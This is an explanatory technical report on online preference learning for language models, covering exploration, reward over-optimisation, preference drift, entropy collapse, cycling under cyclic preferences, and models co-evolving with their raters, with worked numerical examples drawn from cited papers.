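# Exploration in online preference learning when the data shift and feedback is short-sighted

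## What is online preference learning, and why does it need exploration?

Online preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of its own responses. People or a second model pick the better response in each pair, the developer updates the model on those choices, and the updated model writes the next pairs. It is the iterated form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turned text-predicting models into assistants. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA series among the systems built this way. Developers use comparisons because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

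Each comparison gives information about only two responses, and both normally come from the model being trained. A response that the model rarely writes is therefore rarely judged, even if it is good. Exploration means choosing what to compare partly for what we can learn from the result. The case for exploration depends on the details of the training loop.

### The training loop

The *policy* $\pi$ is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. It starts as a copy of a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Round $t$ then goes as follows.

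1. A prompt $x$ arrives.
2. The current policy $\pi_t$ produces two responses, each drawn at random with the policy's own probabilities.
3. A rater picks one. Call the preferred response $y^+$ and the other $y^-$.
4. The learner adds the comparison to all the earlier ones.
5. The learner refits a *reward model* $r$, a function that scores responses so as to predict which of two a rater will prefer.
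6. The learner computes a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that earns high reward under $r$ while staying near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Kang (2026) analyses this form of the loop, with one prompt per round, in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*. In practice, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, earlier methods typically run only a few rounds, with a large batch of comparisons in each.

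Refitting the reward requires an assumption about how raters choose. Let $s(x,y)$ be the rater's immediate judgement of a response, a number that nobody observes directly. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y) - s(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal judgements give a coin toss. A response ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one ahead by 2 wins 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every response to a prompt alters no prediction. The learner looks for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the negative log-likelihood

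$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The policy update in step 6 maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

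$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the update multiplies the reference probabilities. A response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces stays at zero whatever its reward, and a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences: at $\beta = 0.2$, one extra unit of reward raises a response's odds by a factor of $e^5$, about 148.

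Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does steps 5 and 6 at once. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and the reward loss becomes a loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

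A gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, most strongly for pairs that the policy's implied reward currently ranks incorrectly. Kang proves that for pairwise data the two losses are equal whenever the policy is the exact optimum for some reward. In theory, online DPO is therefore the same algorithm as the loop above with a different parameterisation. In practice, the optimiser stops short of the exact minimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, which may be why it overfits more easily.

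### Over-optimisation and fresh comparisons

The learned reward is an estimate, so a policy that maximises it ends up favouring responses whose reward is overestimated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. As optimisation against a small model continued, the score under the large model rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling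 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall for DPO and two related losses. Loosely constrained runs performed best after only a quarter of the data.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound under which the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log n, K\}}$, for $n$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. They tested the dependence on $n$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a five-hundredfold range over which $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows by about 40%. For their smallest reward model, the formula explains 99.2% of the variance in peak reward and plain $\log n$ explains 99.0%, so the data give much stronger evidence against linear growth than for one logarithmic curve over the other. The theorem assumes that the learner chooses its pairs without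 knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover a learner that uses earlier results to choose its next pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

In *offline* training, the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons, usually of the reference policy's responses, and collects no more. In *online* training, the developer keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If the learner covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages and refits the reward at each, the final score rises by $b\,d\log k$. This is an extrapolation that assumes the constants stay fixed and the distances add up, and they ran no multi-stage experiment to check it.

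Direct comparisons favour online training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind found a clear advantage for it that they could not explain by the coverage or quality of the offline data alone. Their offline policies got better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but worse at writing good responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesises that the gap comes from poor regularisation on data that the current policy did not write. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO on win rate but requires new responses and new annotation in every round.

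*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the best theoretical account so far. It centers on *coverage*, which is roughly how well the sampled responses represent the variety in the target policy's responses; $C$ measures how bad coverage can be. An offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within an error of $\varepsilon$. An online learner whose batches are larger than about $C$ needs only on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each update brings the policy nearer the target and makes the next batch more informative. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring other constants, that is $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons offline and roughly $5\,C$ online. The result doesn't rely on an exploration bonus, so it is also the best argument that the plain online loop explores well enough by itself.

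### Regret

Theorists count the cost of learning as *regret*, the total shortfall over all rounds against the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

The choice of $J$ affects the regret bound. One option is the KL-regularised objective $J_\beta$ with the true judgement $s$ in place of $r$. Kang prefers what he calls temperature-zero regret, which scores only the response that the learned reward ranks highest, so the policy's deliberate randomness does not add to its regret. Earlier analyses of the plain loop used KL-regularised regret and had totals growing like $\log T$. Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however large $T$ gets, given a fixed gap between the best response and the rest. When raters' preferences move, a fixed $\pi^*$ is no longer a suitable benchmark, so *dynamic regret* compares $\pi_t$ with the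 best policy of each round.

Regret is the right objective only in some settings. Liu and colleagues distinguish a service that learns from its own users from a project that pays annotators. The service should minimise cumulative regret, because every poor response annoys a user. The project needs a good final policy and a low labelling cost, and the quality of the responses it compares along the way doesn't matter. It can therefore explore much more boldly.

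### A good response that disappears

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are ordinary, with $s = 0$, and C is better, with $s = 1$. The reference policy generates A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. Let $\beta = 0.2$, with 50 pairs in each batch. If $s$ were known exactly, the optimal policy would generate C about 75% of the time.

The first batch contains, on average, two comparisons that involve C. C should win each with probability 73%, so it loses both about 7% of the time. Suppose this happens, and A and B split their comparisons evenly, so the learner gives both a reward of 0. C has two losses and no wins, so the likelihood keeps improving as its reward falls, and the learner needs a limit. If it keeps rewards between $-1$ and $1$, C gets $-1$. The update then multiplies C's odds by $e^{-5}$, and its probability drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 7,300.

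C now appears in about one pair in 3,600, so it takes 73 rounds on average to appear again. If it wins that comparison, it has one win and two losses, its fitted reward is still negative ($-0.69$), and its next appearance is another 16 rounds away. In practice, the error goes uncorrected. Meanwhile, the top-ranked response falls short by 1 in every round, or by about 0.28 by the KL-regularised measure.

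Luck in the other direction does much less harm. If C had won both comparisons, the policy would have written it 75% of the time, and the next batch would have included about 19 comparisons with C, plenty to show whether those wins were luck. In general, the policy collects more data on overrated responses than on underrated ones, so overrating is easier to correct.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls relying on samples from the current policy to explore *passive exploration*. It proves that with two responses and a reference policy that rarely writes the good one, online DPO can remain at least $1/8$ short of the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. During those rounds, the policy may never produce the good response, so there is no feedback on it. *Efficient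 Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) finds a similar exponential inefficiency when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

"Never corrected" is, strictly, too strong. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, no response's probability can fall below $e^{-2B/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so C is always sampled again eventually. Kang's proof relies on this floor. But the constant in the theorem grows at least as fast as $e^{8B/\beta}$ for pairwise comparisons. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, that factor is about $2\times10^{17}$. This is only an upper bound, and the truth may be far milder, but a bound this large gives no useful guarantee for any particular training run.

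Kim and colleagues' result has the same weakness. In the example, a first batch of 5,000 pairs would contain about 196 comparisons with C, and C would come out ahead in practically every run. Their threshold requires a batch large enough for this, and in the worst case it also grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, though they stress that it may be far smaller. The two camps therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the reference policy already writes good responses often enough for a batch of practical size to include them. If it does, the plain loop is probably fine. Otherwise, the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) seems right that online preference optimisation cannot by itself overcome the limits of what the model generates.

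### Three problems in one loop

The example of C assumes a single prompt, fixed raters and a judgement that is right on average. Real training has more problems at once, and they need different remedies.

**The data change during training.** The policy writes the responses, and each round of training changes the policy, so the comparisons in round 10 cover different text from those in round 1. The raters may change too. Such data are *non-stationary*, and a reward model that fits the old comparisons may fit the new ones badly.

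Cutting C's probability to 1 in 7,300 was optimal under the reward estimate at the time. The update is *myopic* because $J_\beta$ places no value on the comparisons that the next policy will bring in. An *exploration bonus* is a term added to the objective to offset this by favouring responses whose reward is still uncertain.

**The rater looks only at the response.** A quick patch to a program may win its comparison today and cause its user a day of extra work next month. Let $U(x,y)$ stand for what people endorse in the long run, once they know the consequences. Feedback given before then is *myopic feedback*. It reveals $s$, which can differ from $U$. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between labels and actual intent as a separate source of over-optimisation that their experiments do not capture. More comparisons of the same kind bring $r$ closer to $s$, but not necessarily to $U$.

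### Notation

Notation varies across papers in this field. For example, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient for Rafailov and colleagues, the amount of label noise in Aouad and colleagues' theory, and a fitted constant for Gao and colleagues. Kang writes $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, and Kim and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\beta$. Each symbol below has the same meaning throughout this report.

| Symbol | Meaning |
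|---|---|
| $r(x,y)$ | learned reward, the current estimate of $s$ |
| $s(x,y)$ | immediate judgement, which drives the rater's choice |
| $U(x,y)$ | what people endorse in the long run |
| $\psi(x,y)$ | features of a response, as a vector; a linear reward is $r = \theta^\top\psi$ |
| $\beta$ | KL coefficient, the price of moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| $\alpha$ | weight of the exploration bonus $G$, as in $J_\beta(\pi) + \alpha\,G(\pi)$ |
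| $\gamma$ | discount on old data: a comparison from $j$ rounds ago counts $\gamma^{j}$, with $0 < \gamma \le 1$ |

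## Why does preference data change during alignment?

The comparisons in a round depend on who writes the responses and who judges them. Let $\mu_t$ be the *sampler* in round $t$, the policy that writes the responses for comparison, and let $P_t(y \succ y')$ be the chance that the raters of that round prefer $y$ to $y'$. The chance of drawing $y$ and $y'$ and recording a win for $y$ is

$$\mu_t(y)\,\mu_t(y')\,P_t(y \succ y').$$

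The data are non-stationary if $\mu_t$ changes, if $P_t$ changes, or both.

In online training, the sampler is the current policy, so $\mu_t$ changes with every update. The old comparisons stay accurate, because the same raters would judge the same pairs the same way, but they carry less information about the text the policy writes now.

Some developers also refresh the reference policy by replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a recent version of the policy. Refreshing does not affect the current comparisons, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not appear in the formula above. It affects the next round, because the next policy is a reweighted copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and generates the next pairs. Each update then starts where the last one ended, rather than from the same fixed reference.

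The rater pool's preferences can change too, so that the same pair of answers gets a different winner. This is called *preference drift*, and it can happen without any individual rater changing their mind. Suppose 70% of a pool always picks the shorter of two answers and the rest always pick the longer. If the developer hires a new pool with only 40% of the first type, the shorter answer's win rate drops from 70% to 40%. New guidelines, such as an instruction to penalise unsupported claims, can also change which answer wins. Events can do the same, for example when an answer names a head of government who then loses an election. People who read a model's output every day may also come to like or dislike its style.

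To detect preference drift, a developer can show raters some old pairs again. If the win rates are unchanged, only the sampler has changed, and the old comparisons are worth keeping. If the win rates differ, some of the old comparisons no longer match current preferences.

### What the sampler does in a single round

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and comparisons are unlimited, the fitted reward is the same whichever pairs the raters see. The sampler, which picks those pairs, then affects only how fast the learner reaches that reward. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) drop the Bradley-Terry assumption in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They consider one prompt with a finite list of responses and write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. They treat these probabilities as known and constant, so any change in their analysis comes from the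 sampler or the reference.

Most of their results concern *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates in place of rewards. Let $W_i(\mu) = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$ be the chance that response $i$ beats a response drawn from the sampler. IPO maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i W_i(\mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the algebra that gave the KL-regularised optimum for rewards gives

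$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\!\big(W_i(\mu)/\beta\big).$$

A response gains probability by beating the responses the sampler writes, so a different sampler can produce a different ranking from the same raters. Suppose there are three responses. Response 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 95% of the time. If the sampler writes response 3 in 80% of cases and the other two in 10% each, response 1 has a win rate of 0.545 and response 2 has 0.855, so IPO favours response 2. If the sampler instead writes responses 1 and 2 in 45% of cases each and response 3 in 10%, the win rates are 0.5275 and 0.5225, so IPO favours response 1.

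Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampler avoids this kind of error for every set of preferences. They also prove that whenever one response beats each of the others more than half of the time, some sampler makes that response the most probable. The samplers in their proof favour the responses that raters prefer, as a well-trained policy would, which supports on-policy sampling. IPO gets the order right under every sampler if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, response $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and at least as often as $j$ beats $k$. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition.

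The sampler still controls how far apart the responses end up. From the closed form, the learned gap between two responses, measured relative to the reference, is

$$\log\!\left(\frac{\pi_i\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}}{\pi_j\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref},j}}\right) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \mu_k\,(P_{ik} - P_{jk}).$$

This is the average, over opponents $k$, of how much more often $i$ beats $k than $j$ does. A weak opponent adds almost nothing to the average, because both responses beat it nearly every time. In an example with 100 responses and Bradley-Terry preferences, the best response has score $s = 1$, the second has $s = 0$, and the other 98 have $s = -4$. The top two beat a poor response 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Against either of the top two, their win rates differ by 23.1 points. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a uniform reference, a uniform sampler makes the best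 response 1.08 times as likely as the second. A sampler that draws one of the top two 98% of the time makes it 3.1 times as likely.

Chen and colleagues generalise this. If preferences are strongly transitive and the sampler shifts towards higher-ranked responses, the gap between $i$ and $j$ widens, provided that $i$'s advantage over $j$ is concentrated against strong opponents. This means that, for every $m$, the average of $P_{ik} - P_{jk}$ over the top $m$ opponents is at least the average over all of them. They show that this condition holds among the good responses when there are a few of them, far enough apart, and a long tail of poor ones, which fairly describes what a language model can write.

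In online training, preference data shift even when the raters and their preferences stay the same. As the policy improves, it generates stronger competing responses, and the same preferences then produce a more lopsided policy.

### Refreshing the reference makes small preferences large

To study many rounds, Chen and colleagues let both the sampled responses and the reference change with the policy. A share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The reference in round $t$ is proportional to $\pi_t^{\rho}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\rho}$, so $\rho = 0$ keeps the original reference and $\rho = 1$ replaces it with the latest policy. (The paper uses $\alpha$ instead of $\rho$.) Both practices exist. Chen and colleagues cite methods that refresh the reference to stabilise training, and Hugging Face's widely used TRL library supports doing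 so.

Suppose there are only two responses and raters prefer the better one 73% of the time. The better response's win rate is then 0.231 higher than the other's, regardless of the sampler. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a fixed reference that gives both responses equal probability, the policy's odds of writing the better response are $e^{0.231/0.2} \approx 3.2$ in every round, a probability of 76%. With $\rho = 1$, the odds grow by that factor each round, and after five rounds the policy writes the better response 99.7% of the time, although raters still prefer it only 73% of the time.

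Partial anchoring helps less than one might expect. If the process settles, setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the update gives

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{W_i(\mu)}{\beta(1-\rho)}\right).$$

So in the long run, a partly refreshed reference is equivalent to a fixed one with KL coefficient $\beta(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.9$, this is one tenth of the $\beta$ the developer chose, and the odds in the two-response example settle at about 100,000 to 1.

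The theorem on entropy collapse covers any finite number of responses. Entropy measures how spread out the policy is, and it is zero when the policy always writes the same response. For strictly strongly transitive preferences and $\rho = 1$, the policy converges to the top response and its entropy falls to zero. For $\rho$ and $\lambda$ below 1, the top response's probability eventually stays above a bound that approaches 1 as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\rho))$ grows with $\lambda$ held fixed. This kind of collapse favors the preferred response, so it is not a failure as measured by win rate. But it removes variety, and with it the chance to find out that some other response was underrated or has since become better.

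### A policy that chases its own tail

If preferences are cyclic, the policy has no top response to converge to. Cycles arise easily when raters weigh several qualities, since one answer may win on accuracy, a second on clarity and a third on brevity. The simplest case is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time, and the policy starts by writing rock 50% of the time, scissors 30% and paper 20%. Let $\beta = 0.5$, and let the latest policy serve as both sampler and reference ($\lambda = \rho = 1$).

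In round 1, rock's win rate against the policy is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.54$. Scissors has 0.38, because the policy writes so much rock, and paper has 0.58 for the same reason. The update multiplies each probability by $e^{W/0.5}$ and rescales. Paper gains most in relative terms, and rock still gains a little. Repeating the step gives:

| Round | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
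|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 14.7% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 13.3% | 48.1% |
| 7 | 19.7% | 17.2% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| 13 | 13.7% | 75.0% | 11.3% |
| 16 | 52.3% | 44.3% | 3.4% |
| 19 | 84.4% | 8.5% | 7.1% |

Paper overtakes rock, scissors overtakes paper, and then rock retakes the lead. The swings also grow, with the leading response peaking at 54%, then 63%, 75% and 84%. The raters never change, but comparisons of rock with scissors make up 30% of the pairs in round 1, 7% in round 7 and 21% in round 13. A developer who looked only at which response was becoming more common might well conclude that the raters had changed.

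For three responses that beat each other with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, Chen and colleagues prove that the balanced policy (one third each) is unstable when

$$\rho^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

With $\rho = 1$, this holds for any amount of on-policy sampling, however large $\beta$ is. In the example, the balanced policy is unstable unless $\rho$ is below about 0.89. Fixing the reference at the balanced policy ($\rho = 0$) removes the cycling. From the same start, the probability of each of the three responses is within two percentage points of one third after three updates.

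They also give a condition under which the process converges from any starting policy, for any preferences, cyclic or not:

$$\rho + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\big\|_2 < 1.$$

The norm measures how far the win rates are from 50%. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the condition guarantees convergence for $\rho$ below 0.31. The condition is much less useful for long lists of responses, because the norm grows with the length of the list even if there are no cycles. With 1,000 strictly ordered responses where the better one always wins, the norm is about 318, so the condition requires a $\beta$ above 159 even with a fixed reference. The condition is easier to satisfy with a larger $\beta$, a smaller $\rho$, and more data from a fixed source. However, using more data from a fixed source conflicts with the evidence that training on the policy's own responses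 works better than offline training.

### How strong is the evidence for cycling and collapse?

The experiments start from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored model responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Chen and colleagues took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 cyclic ones, and they left out the rest. They iterated the update formula 3,000 times on each set. They did not train a language model, so the results show how the formula behaves with realistic inputs.

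On a cyclic example, the policy settled when $\rho$ and $\lambda/\beta$ were both small. It kept oscillating at $\rho = 0.9$ with $\lambda/\beta = 0.4$, and at $\rho = 0.45$ with $\lambda/\beta = 8$. On a transitive example with $\rho = 0.95$, the policy put all its probability on the best response. Averages over all the sets show the same tendencies, though the strength of the oscillation varies a lot across cyclic sets. The same patterns appeared when the researchers estimated each win rate from only five simulated comparisons.

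Two details limit what this supports. First, only 1.6% of the sets were cyclic, even though choosing the quality at random creates cycles, so cycling looks like a rare problem for four responses to an ordinary prompt (longer lists offer more chances for a cycle). Second, the evidence against on-policy sampling is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Its main averages vary $\lambda/\beta$ by changing $\beta$ while holding $\lambda$ at 0.5. When Chen and colleagues varied $\lambda$ separately, in an appendix, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy on transitive preferences. Their collapse bound fits this result better than it first appears to, because its constant contains a factor $1-\lambda$ and the bound becomes vacuous as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A weak KL penalty and a refreshed reference are better supported as causes of collapse than on-policy sampling.

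DPO behaves similarly in their simulations, with one difference. The strength of its cycling depends mostly on $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and hardly on $\rho$.

### Do raters change because of the model?

So far $P$ has been constant. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that exposure to a model changes people, and cite three studies. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that help from a language model alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with a biased assistant shifts people's opinions on the topic. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that people who create with AI produce less varied work as a group.

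These studies measure writing and opinions, which are a step away from choices between two responses. Someone whose opinion on a topic has shifted will plausibly judge answers on that topic differently. How large the effect is, and whether it extends to matters such as style or length, would take repeated judgements of the same pairs by the same people. The rest of Wei and colleagues' work is theory and simulation: it assumes that preferences follow the model and derives what happens then. (Whether training could reward a model for changing people is a separate question.)

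### Fixed preferences as a baseline

The theory builds on a result for raters whose preferences never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) consider a model that generates $K$ candidates, from which a user picks one. The next model learns to imitate the picks, without a reward model or any record of the rejected candidates. This happens when people choose one of four images from an image generator and post it online, where the next generator's developer collects it.

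If $K$ is large, one round of picking and imitating multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward that drives the user's choices. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{tr}$. The result is the KL-regularised optimum with KL coefficient $1/t$, so the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks as training goes on. As with the refreshed reference, each model starts from the last one, and nothing pulls it back to the original.

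Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with fixed preferences, the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}$ times its variance, divided by its maximum. It stops rising only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. The model then writes only the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were at the start, in their original relative proportions (assuming that it wrote them at all). This result requires that the model learn only from selected outputs of its own. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that if models also train on each other's outputs, more human selection can lower alignment.

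One experiment used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the simulated user favoured airplanes, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When the user favoured images that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever the class, the class proportions still became more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

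### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues let the user move as well. A unit vector $\psi(y)$ describes the features of an output, a vector $w_t$ describes what the user currently likes, and the user's judgement is $s_t(y) = w_t^\top\psi(y)$. The user picks among $K$ candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{\tau s_t(y)}$, where a larger $\tau$ means more decisive choices. For $K = 2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. Each round has two updates:

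$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta)\,q(y) + \eta\,\pi_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad w_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,w_t + \kappa\,\bar\psi_{t+1}.$$

The new model learns from a mixture. A share $\eta$ consists of the user's picks, and the rest comes from *reference data* with a fixed distribution $q$, such as real photographs. $H_t(y)$ is the factor by which selection raises or lowers the frequency of $y$. The user's taste then moves a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards $\bar\psi_{t+1}$, the average features of what the new model writes. (The paper has $\beta$ for $\kappa$ and $\varphi$ for $\psi$.)

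A small example shows the effect of the second update. A model writes long answers 90% of the time and short ones 10%. The user slightly prefers short ones, with $w = (0.45, 0.55)$ for long and short. We set $\tau = 5$ and assume many candidates and no reference data. If the user's taste is fixed, the share of short answers rises from 10% to 15%, 23%, 33%, 45% and 58% over five rounds, and eventually to 100%. If the taste moves with $\kappa = 0.3$, the share still reaches 15% after one round, but reading mostly long answers has shifted the user's $w$ to $(0.57, 0.43)$. The share then drops to 8% in the second round and under 2% in the third. Short answers become rare, even though the user initially preferred them, because the model wrote too few of them before the user's taste moved.

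For training on picks alone ($\eta = 1$), Wei and colleagues prove that every output is a possible end point, where the model writes only that output and the user's taste matches it exactly. They also prove *lock-in*, in which an output with a large enough head start takes over and the probability of all other outputs shrinks geometrically. If the outputs have unrelated (orthogonal) features, the head start must be so large that the model already writes the eventual winner more than 87.5% of the time and the user's taste is within 0.25 of its features. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is stable once it is nearly complete, but simulation is needed to find which output wins from an even start.

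### What reference data can do

The second main theorem concerns mixtures. If

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau},$$

the two updates together form a contraction, meaning that any two starting points move closer together in every round. The model and the user then converge to a single equilibrium that does not depend on where they began.

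The condition is extremely strict. At $\tau = 1$, it allows picks to make up less than 0.3% of the training data, and at $\tau = 5$, the value in the experiments, the limit is about one pick in ten billion training examples. The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary. Uniqueness does fail, though, when picks make up a moderate share of the data. For example, with ten classes, orthogonal features, uniform reference data, $\tau = 5$, many candidates, and $\eta = 0.5$, the two update equations have one equilibrium with about 50% airplanes and a matching taste for airplanes, and another with about 50% cats and a taste for cats. The real half of the training data prevents total lock-in, but the starting point still determines which class dominates.

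A simpler argument gives limits that a developer could use. Picking one of $K$ candidates can raise an output's frequency by at most a factor of $K$. If $\eta K < 1$ and the first model matches the reference data, no output exceeds $\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}$ times its frequency in the reference data. For pairs ($K = 2$) with $\eta = 0.1$, this ceiling is 1.125 times the reference frequency. Ferbach and colleagues state the corresponding bound on KL divergence for fixed preferences. The ceiling also holds when preferences drift, because the factor of $K$ applies whatever the user likes in a given round. The argument gives no ceiling when users choose from so many candidates that $\eta K \geq 1$.

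The reference data also guarantee each class a share of at least $(1-\eta)$ times its frequency in $q$. Wei and colleagues use this bound to find the lowest-cost reference data that keep chosen classes above a target share. In their CIFAR-10 test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to stay above 8% each, and assigned these classes high collection costs. Uniform reference data missed the target for all four classes at $\eta = 0.5$, at a cost of 41,000 units per round, and met it at $\eta = 0.2$ for 65,600. The mixture chosen by their method, almost entirely the four protected classes, met the target at $\eta = 0.67$ for 44,043.

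### The simulations of co-evolution

In each of the 20 rounds of the main CIFAR-10 runs, the image generator produced 10,000 candidates, simulated choices selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on 5,000 images for 1,000 steps. The runs used $\tau = 5$, $\kappa = 0.01$ and the limit of many candidates. When the generator trained only on selected images, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of its output if the simulated user initially liked airplanes, and the output shifted to cats if the user initially liked cats. When 90% of the training images were real, both runs stayed close to uniform across classes. At $\eta = 0.5$, airplanes levelled off around 50%. A second type of image generator concentrated more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three repetitions.

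The text experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and AG News, a set of news items in four categories. When the model trained only on the picks of a simulated reader who liked sports, the share of sports items rose above 90% within ten rounds. The same happened for science and technology with a reader who liked that category. Reference data again limited these shares, but less precisely than for images. GPT-2 did not reproduce uniform proportions even when it trained only on uniform reference data. A mixture designed to keep world news at 15% reached 14%, even though Wei and colleagues had raised the target inside their algorithm to allow for the model's errors.

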